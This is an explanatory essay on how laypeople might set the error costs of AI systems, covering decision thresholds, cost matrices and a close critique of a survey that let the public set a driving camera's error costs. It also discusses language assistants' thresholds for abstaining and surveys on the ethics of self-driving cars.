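# Asking Laypeople How an AI System Should Err

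## Two kinds of error and how a system is set to prefer one

An AI system that sorts things into categories, or that must choose whether to answer a question, will sometimes be wrong in one of several ways. A smoke detector, for example, can stay silent during a fire or go off over burnt toast. Unless the sensor improves, its maker can make one of these mistakes rarer only by making the other more common. The same is true of the camera software in a self-driving car and of a language assistant such as ChatGPT. Often an engineer decides which mistake the system should risk more often, or the choice is left to a default setting that no engineer thought about.

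One alternative is to ask laypeople, meaning people without technical knowledge of the system who may use it or be affected by it. Any procedure for getting people to express their preferences is called elicitation. Researchers have asked the public such questions about driving cameras, and similar questions arise for language assistants. To ask these questions sensibly, we first need to know what an answer would change inside the machine, which takes a little arithmetic.

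### Counting misses and false alarms

Software that detects pedestrians from a car's camera can make two kinds of error. A miss is when it fails to report a pedestrian, and a false alarm is when it reports one where there is only road, a shadow or a face on a poster. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily. That is usually just a nuisance, but it can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

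Engineers count these errors in a confusion matrix, a table that records how often each true category received each label. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they run the software on 1,000 image patches, 100 of which show a pedestrian:

| | Software reports a pedestrian | Software reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (100) | 90 found | 10 misses |
| No pedestrian (900) | 30 false alarms | 870 correct |

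Recall is the share of real cases that the software finds, which in the table is 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, which is 90 of 120, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 96%, but it is a poor guide because a program that never reported a pedestrian would still be right on 90% of these patches, with a recall of zero.

Now suppose the engineers make the software more sensitive. It finds 98 of the 100 pedestrians, but the false alarms rise from 30 to 150. Recall rises to 98% and precision falls to about 40%. The new setting avoids 8 misses but adds 120 false alarms, so it is an improvement only if one miss is worse than 15 false alarms. Deciding that requires an error cost, a number for how bad one kind of mistake is relative to another, which the table doesn't include.

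### From a probability to a decision

A modern image classifier outputs a probability for each of its categories, such as "pedestrian", and a separate rule then turns the probabilities into one label. Engineers can change this rule without retraining the network, so it is practical to ask people how serious each kind of error is and adjust the rule to match their answers.

With only two options the rule comes down to a threshold, a probability above which the software reports a pedestrian. Call the probability that a pedestrian is present *p*, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the software reports a pedestrian, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Reporting is the cheaper option when the first product is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

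*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/16, so the car should react to anything with more than about a 6% chance of being a person.

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example. A classifier assigns a patch of an image a 60% probability of being "street" and a 40% probability of being "dog". Overlooking a dog is twice as bad as detecting one that isn't there, so the two errors have losses of 2 and 1. The label "street" then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the label "dog" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The rule therefore picks "dog", although "street" is more probable. The threshold formula gives the same result, because the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and the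 40% probability of "dog" is above it.

In the other example, the software gives "road" a probability of 51% and "human" 49%. If it picks the more probable label, the vehicle drives on. But the decision flips if missing a human is more than about 4% worse than a false alarm, and it is hard to imagine anyone who thinks the difference is that small.

All this relies on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the patches given a 40% chance of being a dog really are dogs. If a network is overconfident, a threshold of one third will not produce the balance of errors that somebody asked for, however carefully they weighed one kind against the other.

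### More than two categories

A street scene contains more than dogs and street. For several categories, the costs go into a cost matrix, with one error cost for every pair of true and predicted category. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule: for each possible label, multiply the cost of each way it could be wrong by the probability of that case, add up the products, and choose the label with the smallest total. In symbols, the rule picks the label *k* that minimises

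Σ *c*(*k*, *y*) × *p*(*y*), summed over all true categories *y*,

where *c*(*k*, *y*) is the cost of predicting *k* when the truth is *y*.

The label with the lowest expected penalty may be neither the most probable one nor the one that would be worst to overlook. Suppose the probabilities are 60% road, 30% parked car and 10% pedestrian. Labelling the patch "road" carries a penalty of 5 if it is really a car and 20 if it is a pedestrian, for an expected penalty of 3.5. Labelling it "pedestrian" carries a penalty of 2 if it is road (an unnecessary hard stop) and 1 if it is a car, for an expected penalty of 1.5. Labelling it "car" carries a penalty of 1 if it is road and 4 if it is a pedestrian, for an expected penalty of 1.0, so the system chooses "car".

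Only the ratios between costs matter, so multiplying every number in the matrix by ten changes no decision. If the numbers come from a questionnaire, a respondent who marks every possible mistake as catastrophic has, mathematically, expressed no preference. For the software to find more humans, the cost of overlooking a human has to rise *relative to* the cost of seeing one who is not there. The matrix also grows quickly with the number of categories. Six categories need 30 error costs, and the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs from European cities, need 342.

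How much can the matrix change what a car detects? Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, took a network that labels every pixel of a street image and varied only the costs. One matrix, which they called altruistic, gave priority to everyone in traffic and to humans above all. An egoistic one served only the safety and comfort of the car's passenger. The comparison was a matrix with all costs equal. For persons in the part of the image where the road usually lies, they found:

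| Error costs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| All equal | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

Recall under the egoistic matrix fell to 54.8% in the part of the image where the pavement usually lies. The researchers made up both matrices and did not claim that either represented anyone's real attitude, so the size of the change does not predict how a car on the market would perform. But the network was the same throughout, so the costs alone produced the change.

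All of this is ordinary engineering. scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, includes a tool that tunes a classifier's threshold to the penalties assigned to each cell of the confusion matrix, but people have to choose those penalties.

### An assistant that may answer or decline

A language assistant faces a similar choice when it is unsure of a fact. It can answer and perhaps be wrong, or it can decline. (Assistants also decline for safety, when a request looks harmful. That kind of refusal has its own two errors, helping with something dangerous and turning away something innocent, but here the refusal is from uncertainty.)

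Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat the choice between answering and declining as a scoring problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. If the assistant's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so the assistant should decline below that level. In general, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the same formula as in the pedestrian example, with a wrong answer (3 points lost) in place of the false alarm and a needless refusal (1 point forgone) in place of the miss.

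Rearranging the formula gives the penalty for a desired threshold *t* as *t*/(1 − *t*). The earlier preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is evidently an error, since the formula beside it gives 3.

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so a refusal scores the same as a mistake. With no penalty for mistakes, *L* is zero, the threshold is zero, and the best policy is to guess every time. Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors. Developers who pick models by accuracy are therefore setting the penalty for errors at zero, whether or not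 they mean to.

An AI system has something like a threshold for answering even when nobody has stated one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%, even though it had no instruction about a threshold. Users might have chosen that threshold for a pub quiz, but surely not for questions about the dose of a medicine.

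This behaviour is harder to change in an assistant than in a camera, because writing a threshold into the instructions does not reliably set it. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from late 2025 how wrong answers would be penalised. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found even less response to the threshold in small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, and without it the models declined slightly less at the higher threshold.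 The small models may just be weak at following such instructions. Even so, someone has to check an assistant's behaviour before assuming that it follows the threshold users have chosen.

### The default is a choice too

Most classifiers choose the most probable category, without anyone having written down a cost matrix. This can be called the equal-cost rule. If every mistake has a cost of 1 and every correct label a cost of 0, the expected cost of a label is the probability that it is wrong, so the most probable label has the lowest expected cost. The usual default is therefore equivalent to a cost matrix, and it includes the value judgement that mistaking a pedestrian for road is exactly as bad as mistaking road for a pedestrian. Chan and colleagues call this the "robotistic" attitude and point out that these costs apply before anybody has discussed them.

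The equal-cost rule maximises accuracy, which is not a neutral goal because it counts every mistake equally. That is fine in a program that sorts holiday photographs, where it hardly matters which kind of error the program makes, but in traffic it matters a good deal. When the network is very unsure, the rule also tends to favour categories that are common in the training images, such as road and buildings, over people and traffic signs, which take up fewer pixels.

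The maximum likelihood rule also has a claim to be mathematically natural. It picks the category the image is most typical of, ignoring how common each category is. This amounts to treating it as a worse error to overlook a category the rarer that category is. Chan and colleagues noted in 2019 that this rule overlooks far fewer objects of rare kinds but produces many more false alarms. The two rules imply different cost matrices, and mathematics does not determine which one to use.

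### Who should choose the costs

The basic case for asking the public is that experts may be unable to settle how many needless emergency stops are worth accepting to detect one more pedestrian. An engineer can measure how many such stops a given setting causes for each additional pedestrian it detects, but expertise in neural networks does not determine how many are acceptable. Expertise in ethics may not either, because ethicists disagree about which moral theory is right, and different theories may imply different answers.

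In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. As Chan and colleagues read them, the rules partly rank the possible errors. Systems must accept damage to animals or property where this prevents injury to people, so they cannot treat all errors alike. The commission also wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, that would push the threshold for classifying something as a pedestrian towards zero. The car would brake all the time, nobody would use it, and any lives it might have saved compared with human drivers would be lost. Some balance is therefore needed, but the German rules do not specify it. An expert group of the European Commission came closer to saying who should decide. It wrote that nobody can apply ethical principles mechanically from the top down, and that the design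 of automated vehicles should result from "inclusive deliberation processes involving relevant stakeholders and the wider public".

Under one safety definition used in the car industry, a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition is difficult to apply without finding out what society thinks. The philosopher Jason Millar adds an argument from consent, comparing some of a car's life-and-death choices to medical decisions at the end of life, where a doctor must seek the patient's agreement. For assistants, how bad an error is depends on the user and the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

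An old objection to all this is that what people think is not the same as what is right. A majority can be content with a setting that endangers a minority, such as wheelchair users, whose movements in traffic other people may never have had to consider. The Moral Machine experiment, the best-known attempt to ask the public about machine ethics, shows the danger. It collected over 40 million decisions from more than two million people about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some of its scenarios set executives against homeless people. Critics replied that a car that drew that distinction at all might violate basic human rights, whatever the respondents preferred. Experts and legislators can rule out some answers, which no poll can do. The European expert group would also allow cars to give vulnerable groups extra protection to redress existing inequalities, a policy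 that a simple average of public opinion might never produce.

There is also a practical case for leaving the choice to specialists. People are bad at reasoning with small probabilities, and a respondent who fills in a cost matrix cannot see how the numbers will affect the car's driving. Safety also depends on the whole vehicle. Radar may catch what the camera misses, and the software that plans the car's path may ignore an absurd report, so the right penalties for the camera's errors depend on parts of the car that a layperson has never heard of. For assistants, Kalai and colleagues called it impractical in 2025 to match penalties to real harms, because the harms vary by problem, application and user group. They preferred to state some threshold openly, even an arbitrary one.

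These objections are strongest against copying the public's average numbers straight into a product. They are weaker against asking the public within limits that law and expert review have already set. Leaving the decision to experts would still require a value judgement, but fewer people would make it. Whether ordinary people can understand what they are being asked well enough to give a usable answer is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues asked them in an online survey how serious different errors by a car's camera would be.

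## A survey that let the public set a car camera's error costs

The survey ran online from June 2019 to November 2020 and collected 5,045 answers from 520 people. Chan and colleagues, who included engineers from the Volkswagen group, then put the average answers into a vision network and counted how many people it overlooked in photographs of European streets. The network overlooked fewer people with the public's costs than under the equal-cost rule. But the costs set by respondents who thought it worst to mistake a human for road did not lead to the fewest people being overlooked.

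### What respondents rated

Each screen showed a Cityscapes photograph with one object highlighted, and respondents rated how serious it would be if the car put that object in each of the wrong categories. To keep the task manageable, the researchers merged the 19 Cityscapes categories into six, which left 30 error costs to fill in:

| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| Drivable | Road |
| Nondrivable | Pavement, grass and other open ground |
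| Static | Buildings, walls, fences, poles, plants |
| Info | Traffic lights and signs |
| Human | Pedestrians and riders |
| Dynamic | Cars, lorries, buses, trains, motorcycles, bicycles |

The survey left out the sky, because overlooking it endangers nobody. Merging categories also took some choices away from respondents. They could not say that overlooking a child is worse than overlooking an adult, or that a bicycle should count differently from a bus. Animals did not appear, because Cityscapes has no category for them.

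The respondents answered with five sliders, one for each wrong category. Each slider showed how serious an error was compared with confusing a car with a bus. Its seven positions were powers of ten, from 1 (equally serious) to 1,000,000 times as serious. Some positions also had a description in words: 1 was "marginal", 10 "nearly harmless", 100 "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 "fatal". The researchers chose powers of ten because their earlier experiments had shown that the network's output changes gradually only when costs differ on this scale. They decided against using a simpler scale and converting the answers afterwards, partly because they wanted to find out whether laypeople can set the real numbers directly.

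Every question was about overlooking the highlighted object. When the photograph highlighted a pedestrian, one slider gave the cost of mistaking a human for road. The cost of mistaking road for a human came from other screens, where the road was highlighted. Respondents were therefore never asked to weigh a missed pedestrian against a false alarm, although the software depends on the ratio of those two costs. The researchers had to calculate it from separate answers, often from different people.

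The website randomly assigned each respondent to answer as a passenger of the self-driving car or as an "external" road user, such as a pedestrian. Both groups saw the same pictures, taken from the car, and respondents kept their role until they stopped answering. The passengers gave 2,744 answers and the external group gave 2,301.

The respondents were volunteers and did not represent the public as a whole. More than three quarters of those who gave their age were 24 or younger. About 85% had a driving licence, and only about one in seven mostly walked or cycled. Chan and colleagues also warn that the respondents came from a limited region, so their answers may not apply in countries with different habits on the road.

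### The costs they gave

On average, passengers rated mistaking a human for drivable road as 10^4.74 (about 55,000) times as bad as confusing a car with a bus. Road users outside the car put the figure at 10^5.51 (about 324,000). The gap between men and women was even wider, with men averaging 10^4.60 (about 40,000) and women 10^5.65 (about 447,000).

These gaps correspond to small differences in slider position, because each step on the slider is a factor of ten. The researchers averaged the positions, and passengers and external road users were only about three quarters of a step apart, which is a factor of six. Men and women were about one step apart. It is hard to tell from the averages whether the gap between the roles reflects a real difference in values or a slight difference in how people moved the slider.

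The scale also stopped at 10^6. Because the sliders moved in whole powers of ten, the external group's average of 10^5.51 is possible only if at least half of its answers were at that maximum. For women, the share must have been at least 65%. Many respondents may have thought driving over a person was even worse relative to the other errors, but they could not rate it any higher. If they also gave high ratings to less serious errors, the ceiling narrowed the gap between those errors and driving over a person.

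Respondents as a whole differed more from the equal-cost rule than groups of respondents differed from each other. Chan and colleagues compared pairs of cost matrices by adding up the differences between corresponding cells. The total was 14.4 between all respondents and the equal-cost matrix, 4.0 between passengers and external road users, and 3.6 between women and men. They conclude that people's preferences are fairly alike when compared with the machine's default. That is probably right, but the survey's design made this result likely. People who see five sliders tend to set them at different values, and any unequal answers differ from a matrix in which all costs are the same.

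### How many people the camera overlooked

The researchers tested the matrices on DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel of an image, using a version trained by Nvidia and published in 2019. It was among the best of its time, but vision research has since moved on. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes growing interest in large pretrained models for a related task, finding kinds of objects that were absent from a driving network's training data. A newer network would give different counts. Error costs can change a label only where the network is uncertain, so they might change fewer labels with a better network.

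The test used 500 Cityscapes images and two zones in front of the car. The zones reached 46.5 and 20.6 metres, which the researchers took as the braking distances at 50 and 30 km/h. A person counted as overlooked if the network labelled half or less of that person's pixels as human. Recall and precision in the table are also for humans, measured in pixels over all the images.

| Source of the costs | Cost of taking a human for road | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Recall | Precision |
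|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 10^4.74 | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Men | 10^4.60 | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Women | 10^5.65 | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| External road users | 10^5.51 | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Equal-cost rule | Same as all others | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |

The system was better at finding people with any group's costs than with the equal-cost rule. With the passengers' costs, it overlooked 211 fewer people than with the equal-cost rule in the larger zone and 13 fewer in the smaller one. The equal-cost rule probably does badly here because it can neglect rare categories such as people. *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, 2022) also describes this weakness.

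The gain came with more false alarms. Precision for humans fell by 3.2 percentage points under the passengers' costs and by 2.0 points under the external group's. The number of pixels wrongly labelled as human rose by more than a third under the passengers' costs, from about 1.76 million to 2.38 million. Chan and colleagues suggest that the larger loss of precision could still be acceptable if it prevents life-threatening situations. Their discussion of industrial use describes the false positive rate as almost unchanged, which is accurate when the rate is measured as a share of all pixels.

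The effect on the road would depend on where those pixels are. In the example images, the outlines of people mainly grew slightly thicker. A thicker outline would hardly bother a passenger, but a phantom pedestrian in the middle of the lane could make the car brake hard. A pixel-level precision score does not distinguish between these errors, so we cannot tell from the survey's results how many unnecessary stops a passenger would have to accept.

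The network also became worse at labelling the scene as a whole. A standard score for how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones fell from 90.0% to 81.6% when the researchers used the average costs of all respondents. Some of that drop may have occurred because the survey had no costs for sky, so the network could no longer label anything as sky.

Even so, the public's costs were much less lopsided than those in the "altruistic" matrix that Chan and colleagues made up in 2019, which found nearly every person but cut precision to about 41%. That matrix set the cost of mistaking a human for road at 1,000 and the cost of the opposite mistake at 1. The survey's respondents used much larger numbers, but the ratio between their two costs was only about 10 for passengers and 30 for external road users.

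One of the totals printed beside these counts does not match its percentages. The table gives 2,394 people within the braking distance at 50 km/h and reports the passengers' 534 overlooked people as 13.5%, but 534 is 22.3% of 2,394. All five percentages in that row fit a total of just over 3,940, while those for the smaller zone fit their own total of 817. The researchers may have divided by everyone in the image set, however far away. *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (2023) counts 3,450 persons and 542 riders in a partial version of the Cityscapes validation images. Their sum, 3,992, is close to 3,940 but does not prove this explanation.

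If 2,394 is the right total, the equal-cost rule missed 31% of the people within braking distance, not 19%. The error doesn't affect the comparison between groups, which uses the counts, but it would matter to anyone who quotes the percentages as a measure of how safe the camera was.

### Why the higher costs overlooked more people

External road users set the cost of mistaking a human for road about six times as high as passengers did, yet, strangely, the camera using their costs overlooked 73 more people. The same reversal appeared between women and men, with the camera using the higher cost overlooking 49 more people.

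An invented example with two categories shows how someone can give a missed pedestrian a higher cost and still get a camera that reports fewer pedestrians. Anna gives a miss a cost of 1,000 and a false alarm a cost of 10. By the threshold formula, her camera reports a pedestrian when the probability is above 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. Ben worries more about both mistakes. He gives a miss 10,000 and a false alarm 1,000, so his threshold is 1,000/(1,000 + 10,000), or about 9%. If a shape at the kerb has a 5% chance of being a person, Anna's camera reports it and Ben's does not. Ben's threshold is higher because he made a miss ten times as costly as Anna did, but a false alarm a hundred times as costly.

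Chan and colleagues explain their result by the fact that only relative costs matter. The external group and the women generally gave higher costs both for missing humans and for seeing humans who are not there. A higher cost for missing humans makes the camera more sensitive to people, while a higher cost for false sightings makes it less sensitive. The researchers think respondents who gave high costs for all errors, hoping for more cautious driving, probably did not foresee that the effects would partly cancel.

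The published matrices show that this explanation is incomplete for humans and road. External road users rated the false alarm as worse than passengers did, at 10^4.03 against 10^3.72, but they rated a miss as worse by an even larger factor. If the camera had to choose between human and road, it would report a human above a probability of about 3% with the external group's costs, and above about 9% with the passengers'. The external group's camera would therefore have been the more sensitive one if the network had confused people only with road.

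The cancelling shows up elsewhere, in the costs of confusing humans with the "dynamic" category, which is mostly vehicles. Dividing the cost of missing a human by the cost of the opposite mistake gives these ratios:

| Source of the costs | Human and road | Human and vehicle | Overlooked within 46.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 10 | 1.0 | 534 |
| Men | 7 | 0.85 | 550 |
| Women | 32 | 0.60 | 599 |
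| External road users | 30 | 0.44 | 607 |

Ranking the four groups by their ratio for humans and vehicles gives the same order as ranking them by the number of people overlooked, but ranking them by their ratio for humans and road does not. A human-vehicle ratio below 1 means that the group considered it worse to mistake a vehicle for a human than a human for a vehicle. Suppose the network gives a patch a 60% chance of being a human and a 40% chance of being a vehicle. Under the passengers' costs, it picks "human". Under the external group's costs, the expected cost is about 1,260 (0.4 × 10^3.50) for "human" and about 830 (0.6 × 10^3.14) for "vehicle", so it picks "vehicle" although a human is more likely.

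This would matter most for people partly hidden by a car, who are a large part of the problem. In 2019 experiments with another version of DeepLabV3+, Chan and colleagues noticed that the network misclassified people only when they were not fully visible, such as someone standing behind a car or around a corner.

Still, the explanation is not certain. It rests on comparing only four groups, which are the same respondents divided in two ways. All 30 costs can influence a label, and the cost of mistaking a vehicle for a human differed between the roles by only about a third of a slider step. Changing just the two costs for humans and vehicles and counting again would test the explanation.

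If this is right, the reversal may be less of a failure than it seems. The table counts a person the network labels as a parked car as overlooked, but the self-driving car would presumably not drive into a parked car either. One respondent similarly argued that confusing static and dynamic objects is less serious because the car should swerve either way. The external group may have cared mostly about people the car mistakes for empty road, and their error costs were well suited to finding those people. The table does not separate people mistaken for road from people mistaken for vehicles, so it cannot show whether the external group got what they wanted.

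The label still matters, because a pedestrian, unlike a parked car, may step into the lane. But probably few respondents thought about such consequences while they moved the sliders. Chan and colleagues suggest that future surveys show respondents a bird's-eye view of which people the camera would detect and which it would overlook under their chosen error costs.

### How hard the task was

At the end, the researchers asked respondents how complicated the survey had been, from 1 (very simple) through 3 ("challenging") to 5 (extremely complicated). The 412 ratings averaged 3.04, with a standard deviation of 0.88. The other 108 of the 520 respondents gave no rating, and those who found the survey hardest were perhaps the most likely to leave before reaching the question. A difficulty rating also doesn't test understanding, since a person who misread the scale may have found the survey easy.

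The written comments are more worrying. Several respondents complained about the scale. One could not work out how to set each slider to match the others, and another found the reference values hard to judge. A third would have preferred school grades or marks from 1 to 10, and wrote, "As a non-specialist it is very complicated to understand the evaluation criteria". Others said too many details went into each decision, or that they struggled to put themselves in an AI's position.

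The scale caused trouble because mistaking a car for a bus hardly matters in most situations, and few people have a feeling for what a million times such a small harm amounts to. The descriptions made the task easier, but they also made the answers harder to interpret. A respondent could choose "fatal" for one mistake and "fairly harmless" for another without looking at the numbers, and the software would treat the first as exactly 10,000 times as bad. A scale from 1 to 10 would have spared respondents the large numbers, but someone would then have had to decide how many mistakes rated 3 are as bad as one rated 9, and that decision would have set the thresholds.

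Some respondents said they understood certain questions only after answering them several times, or got a sense of what to rate higher only as the survey went on. The average respondent gave fewer than ten answers, so a good part of the data may come from people who were still learning the task. The averages give these early answers the same weight as later ones. Recalculating the averages without each person's first few answers would show whether this made a difference.

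Chan and colleagues think some respondents had so much to keep in mind that they fell back on simpler rules of thumb. One obvious rule would be to rate every mistake involving a human as very serious, whether the system mistakes a human for something else or something else for a human. That seems safe, but the two ratings cancel each other out.

### Whether the groups really differed

To test whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain, the researchers calculated an F-statistic, which divides the variation between the groups' averages by the variation within the groups. A large value suggests a real difference. To see how large it could get by chance, they randomly shuffled the group labels a million times, recalculating it each time. The shuffled data gave a larger value than the real data in 0.52% of shuffles when comparing passengers with external road users, and in none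 when comparing women with men. Taken at face value, both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The mathematical appendix numbers the answers but not the people who gave them, and the researchers describe assigning groups at random to the individual cost valuations, so they appear to have shuffled answers rather than people. Answers from one person are not independent, because some people will mark nearly everything as fatal and others will rarely go above 100. Suppose that a respondent in the external group gives ten very high answers. In the real data, all ten raise that group's average. In the shuffled data, about half of them end up in the passenger group, so their effect on the difference between the groups mostly cancels. Shuffling answers makes chance differences look smaller than they are, so the reported percentages are probably too low.

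Anyone with the original data could easily fix this by keeping each person's answers together when shuffling. None of the million shuffles matched the difference between women and men, so it is more likely to hold up than the difference between the roles. The difference between the roles is easier to interpret, though. The website assigned the roles at random, so a real difference between them would be an effect of the role. Women and men may also differ in other ways that affect their answers, such as what they study or how comfortable they are with a technical questionnaire.

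Even a sound test of this kind would show only that the cost matrices differ somewhere. The gap between 534 and 607 overlooked people could still be due to chance, because the count depends on a few ratios in the matrix, while the test covers all the costs at once. To check this, the researchers could repeatedly split the respondents into two random groups, run the camera with each group's average costs, and see how often the counts differ by 73 or more. This would take little computing because the network needs no retraining.

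## Choosing whose position the respondent speaks from

Chan and colleagues told some of their respondents to answer as passengers and the others as road users outside the car. They could also have let people answer as themselves, asked what would be best for everyone, or asked them to choose without knowing who in the scenario they would be. Experiments suggest that people sometimes answer these versions of the question differently.

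### Four positions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how bad people think it is when a car's camera labels a pedestrian as road. The researcher can put the question in at least four ways:

| Position | The question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | How bad would this be for you, given how you get around? | The interests of whoever happens to respond |
| An assigned role | Imagine you are the pedestrian. How bad is it? | What people think the role is like, mixed with their own views |
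| A citizen | How should all cars weigh this mistake? | A moral judgement about a rule for everyone |
| Someone who does not know | You may turn out to be the passenger or the pedestrian. Which setting do you want? | What people choose when they cannot favour themselves |

Respondents should answer as themselves when the person who chooses the setting also suffers the errors, as with an app that sorts holiday photographs. On a public road, answering this way makes the result depend on who responds. Most of Chan and colleagues' respondents were young people with a driving licence, so if they had answered as themselves, the weights given to the camera's errors would have come mainly from drivers.

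Assigning roles partly solves this, because a researcher can ask as many respondents as the study needs to answer as pedestrians. But a student who imagines using a wheelchair doesn't know what wheelchair users know about kerbs and impatient drivers, so the role is no substitute for asking them. Asking respondents to answer as citizens suits a regulator who must write one rule for all cars. Not telling respondents which position they would occupy is most useful where one group could otherwise bias the rule in its own favour.

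The same choice arises for language assistants, since the person who asks is not always the person harmed by a wrong answer. For example, a carer may ask about the dose of a medicine that a patient will take. A survey of users alone would miss the patient's view of how often the assistant should decline to answer when it is unsure.

### The engineers' version of two roles

A developer may be tempted to skip the survey and guess what each role would want. In effect, Chan and colleagues did this in 2019 with their "egoistic" and "altruistic" matrices, though only to show that costs matter. These are the costs each matrix gives when the network labels something as road and it is really something else:

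| What is really there | Altruistic cost | Egoistic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement or open ground | 1 | 1 |
| Building, wall or plant | 10 | 1,000 |
| Traffic light or sign | 100 | 100 |
| Human | 1,000 | 10 |
| Vehicle | 100 | 100 |

The egoistic matrix gives buildings the highest cost, presumably because hitting a wall hurts the person in the car. With these costs, the network found 99.9% of the building pixels in the part of the image where the road usually lies. But only 15% of the pixels it labelled as building there were building, compared with 81% under equal costs. Even a selfish passenger would hardly want to ride in a car that so often detected buildings where there were none. The network also missed far more people, as the first section described, and probably labelled some of them as building.

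Respondents given the passenger role in the later survey on average rated mistaking a human for road as about six times as bad as mistaking a building or other static object for road (10^4.74 against 10^3.97). The engineers' egoist instead rated the building mistake as 100 times worse than the human one, so the two ratios differ by a factor of about 600. Asking people to imagine being a passenger doesn't tell them to be selfish, so many may have kept answering as decent citizens.

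### When the picture does not match the role

The survey's external group had a further difficulty. They were asked in a line of text to imagine being a pedestrian outside the car, but every photograph showed the street from the car, which was the right view only for the passengers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the external group had to take an extra mental step from the view on the screen to a pedestrian's view.

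The two groups therefore differed in two ways: they had different roles, and only one group had pictures that fitted its role. The difference between their answers combines the effects of the role and the mismatch, and we can't be sure whether the mismatch made that difference larger or smaller.

It may have made the groups look too similar. Suppose a third of the external group forgot the text and answered like the average passenger. The observed gap in the cost of mistaking a human for road, about three quarters of a slider step, would then come from the other two thirds. Their own gap would be about 1.15 steps, a factor of 14 instead of six. (The share can't have been much larger than that. Above about 39%, the remaining respondents' average would have to lie beyond the end of the slider.)

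But the mismatch may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Some people who found the task tiring could have stopped making fine distinctions and rated everything as very serious, and the external group had the more tiring task. The researchers' statistical test can't rule this out, because it tests only whether the groups' answers differed, not why.

A follow-up survey could separate the effect of the role from that of the picture by showing half of the people in each role the scene from inside the car and the other half the scene from the pavement. If the pavement pictures raised the costs whatever the role, some of the effect attributed to the role in the original survey would be due to the picture.

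### Approving of a car and not wanting to buy it

People can also give different answers from two positions they actually occupy. The best-known example is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that must choose whom to kill. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how such cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one.

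In the third survey, 259 people imagined being in the car themselves. They rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality even when they imagined a family member beside them. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave the car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

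Respondents approved of the car as citizens, but as buyers they mostly didn't want it. Someone can consistently hold both views, just as they can favour a tax and hope to pay little of it. A manufacturer forecasting sales needs the buyer's answer, while a regulator has more use for the citizen's, so it would be a mistake to use either answer for the other purpose.

The answers people gave as citizens also depended on what they were asked to decide. People who called the sacrifice moral were reluctant to have the law require it, and their average agreement with such a law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of considering buying a car fell from 59 without the regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

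The contrast between citizens and buyers is often overstated. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents in the third survey who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, and that most cars carry only one person. So a researcher who asks about "your own car" should also say who is in it. The answers came from paid online participants at a time when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also urges caution about drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

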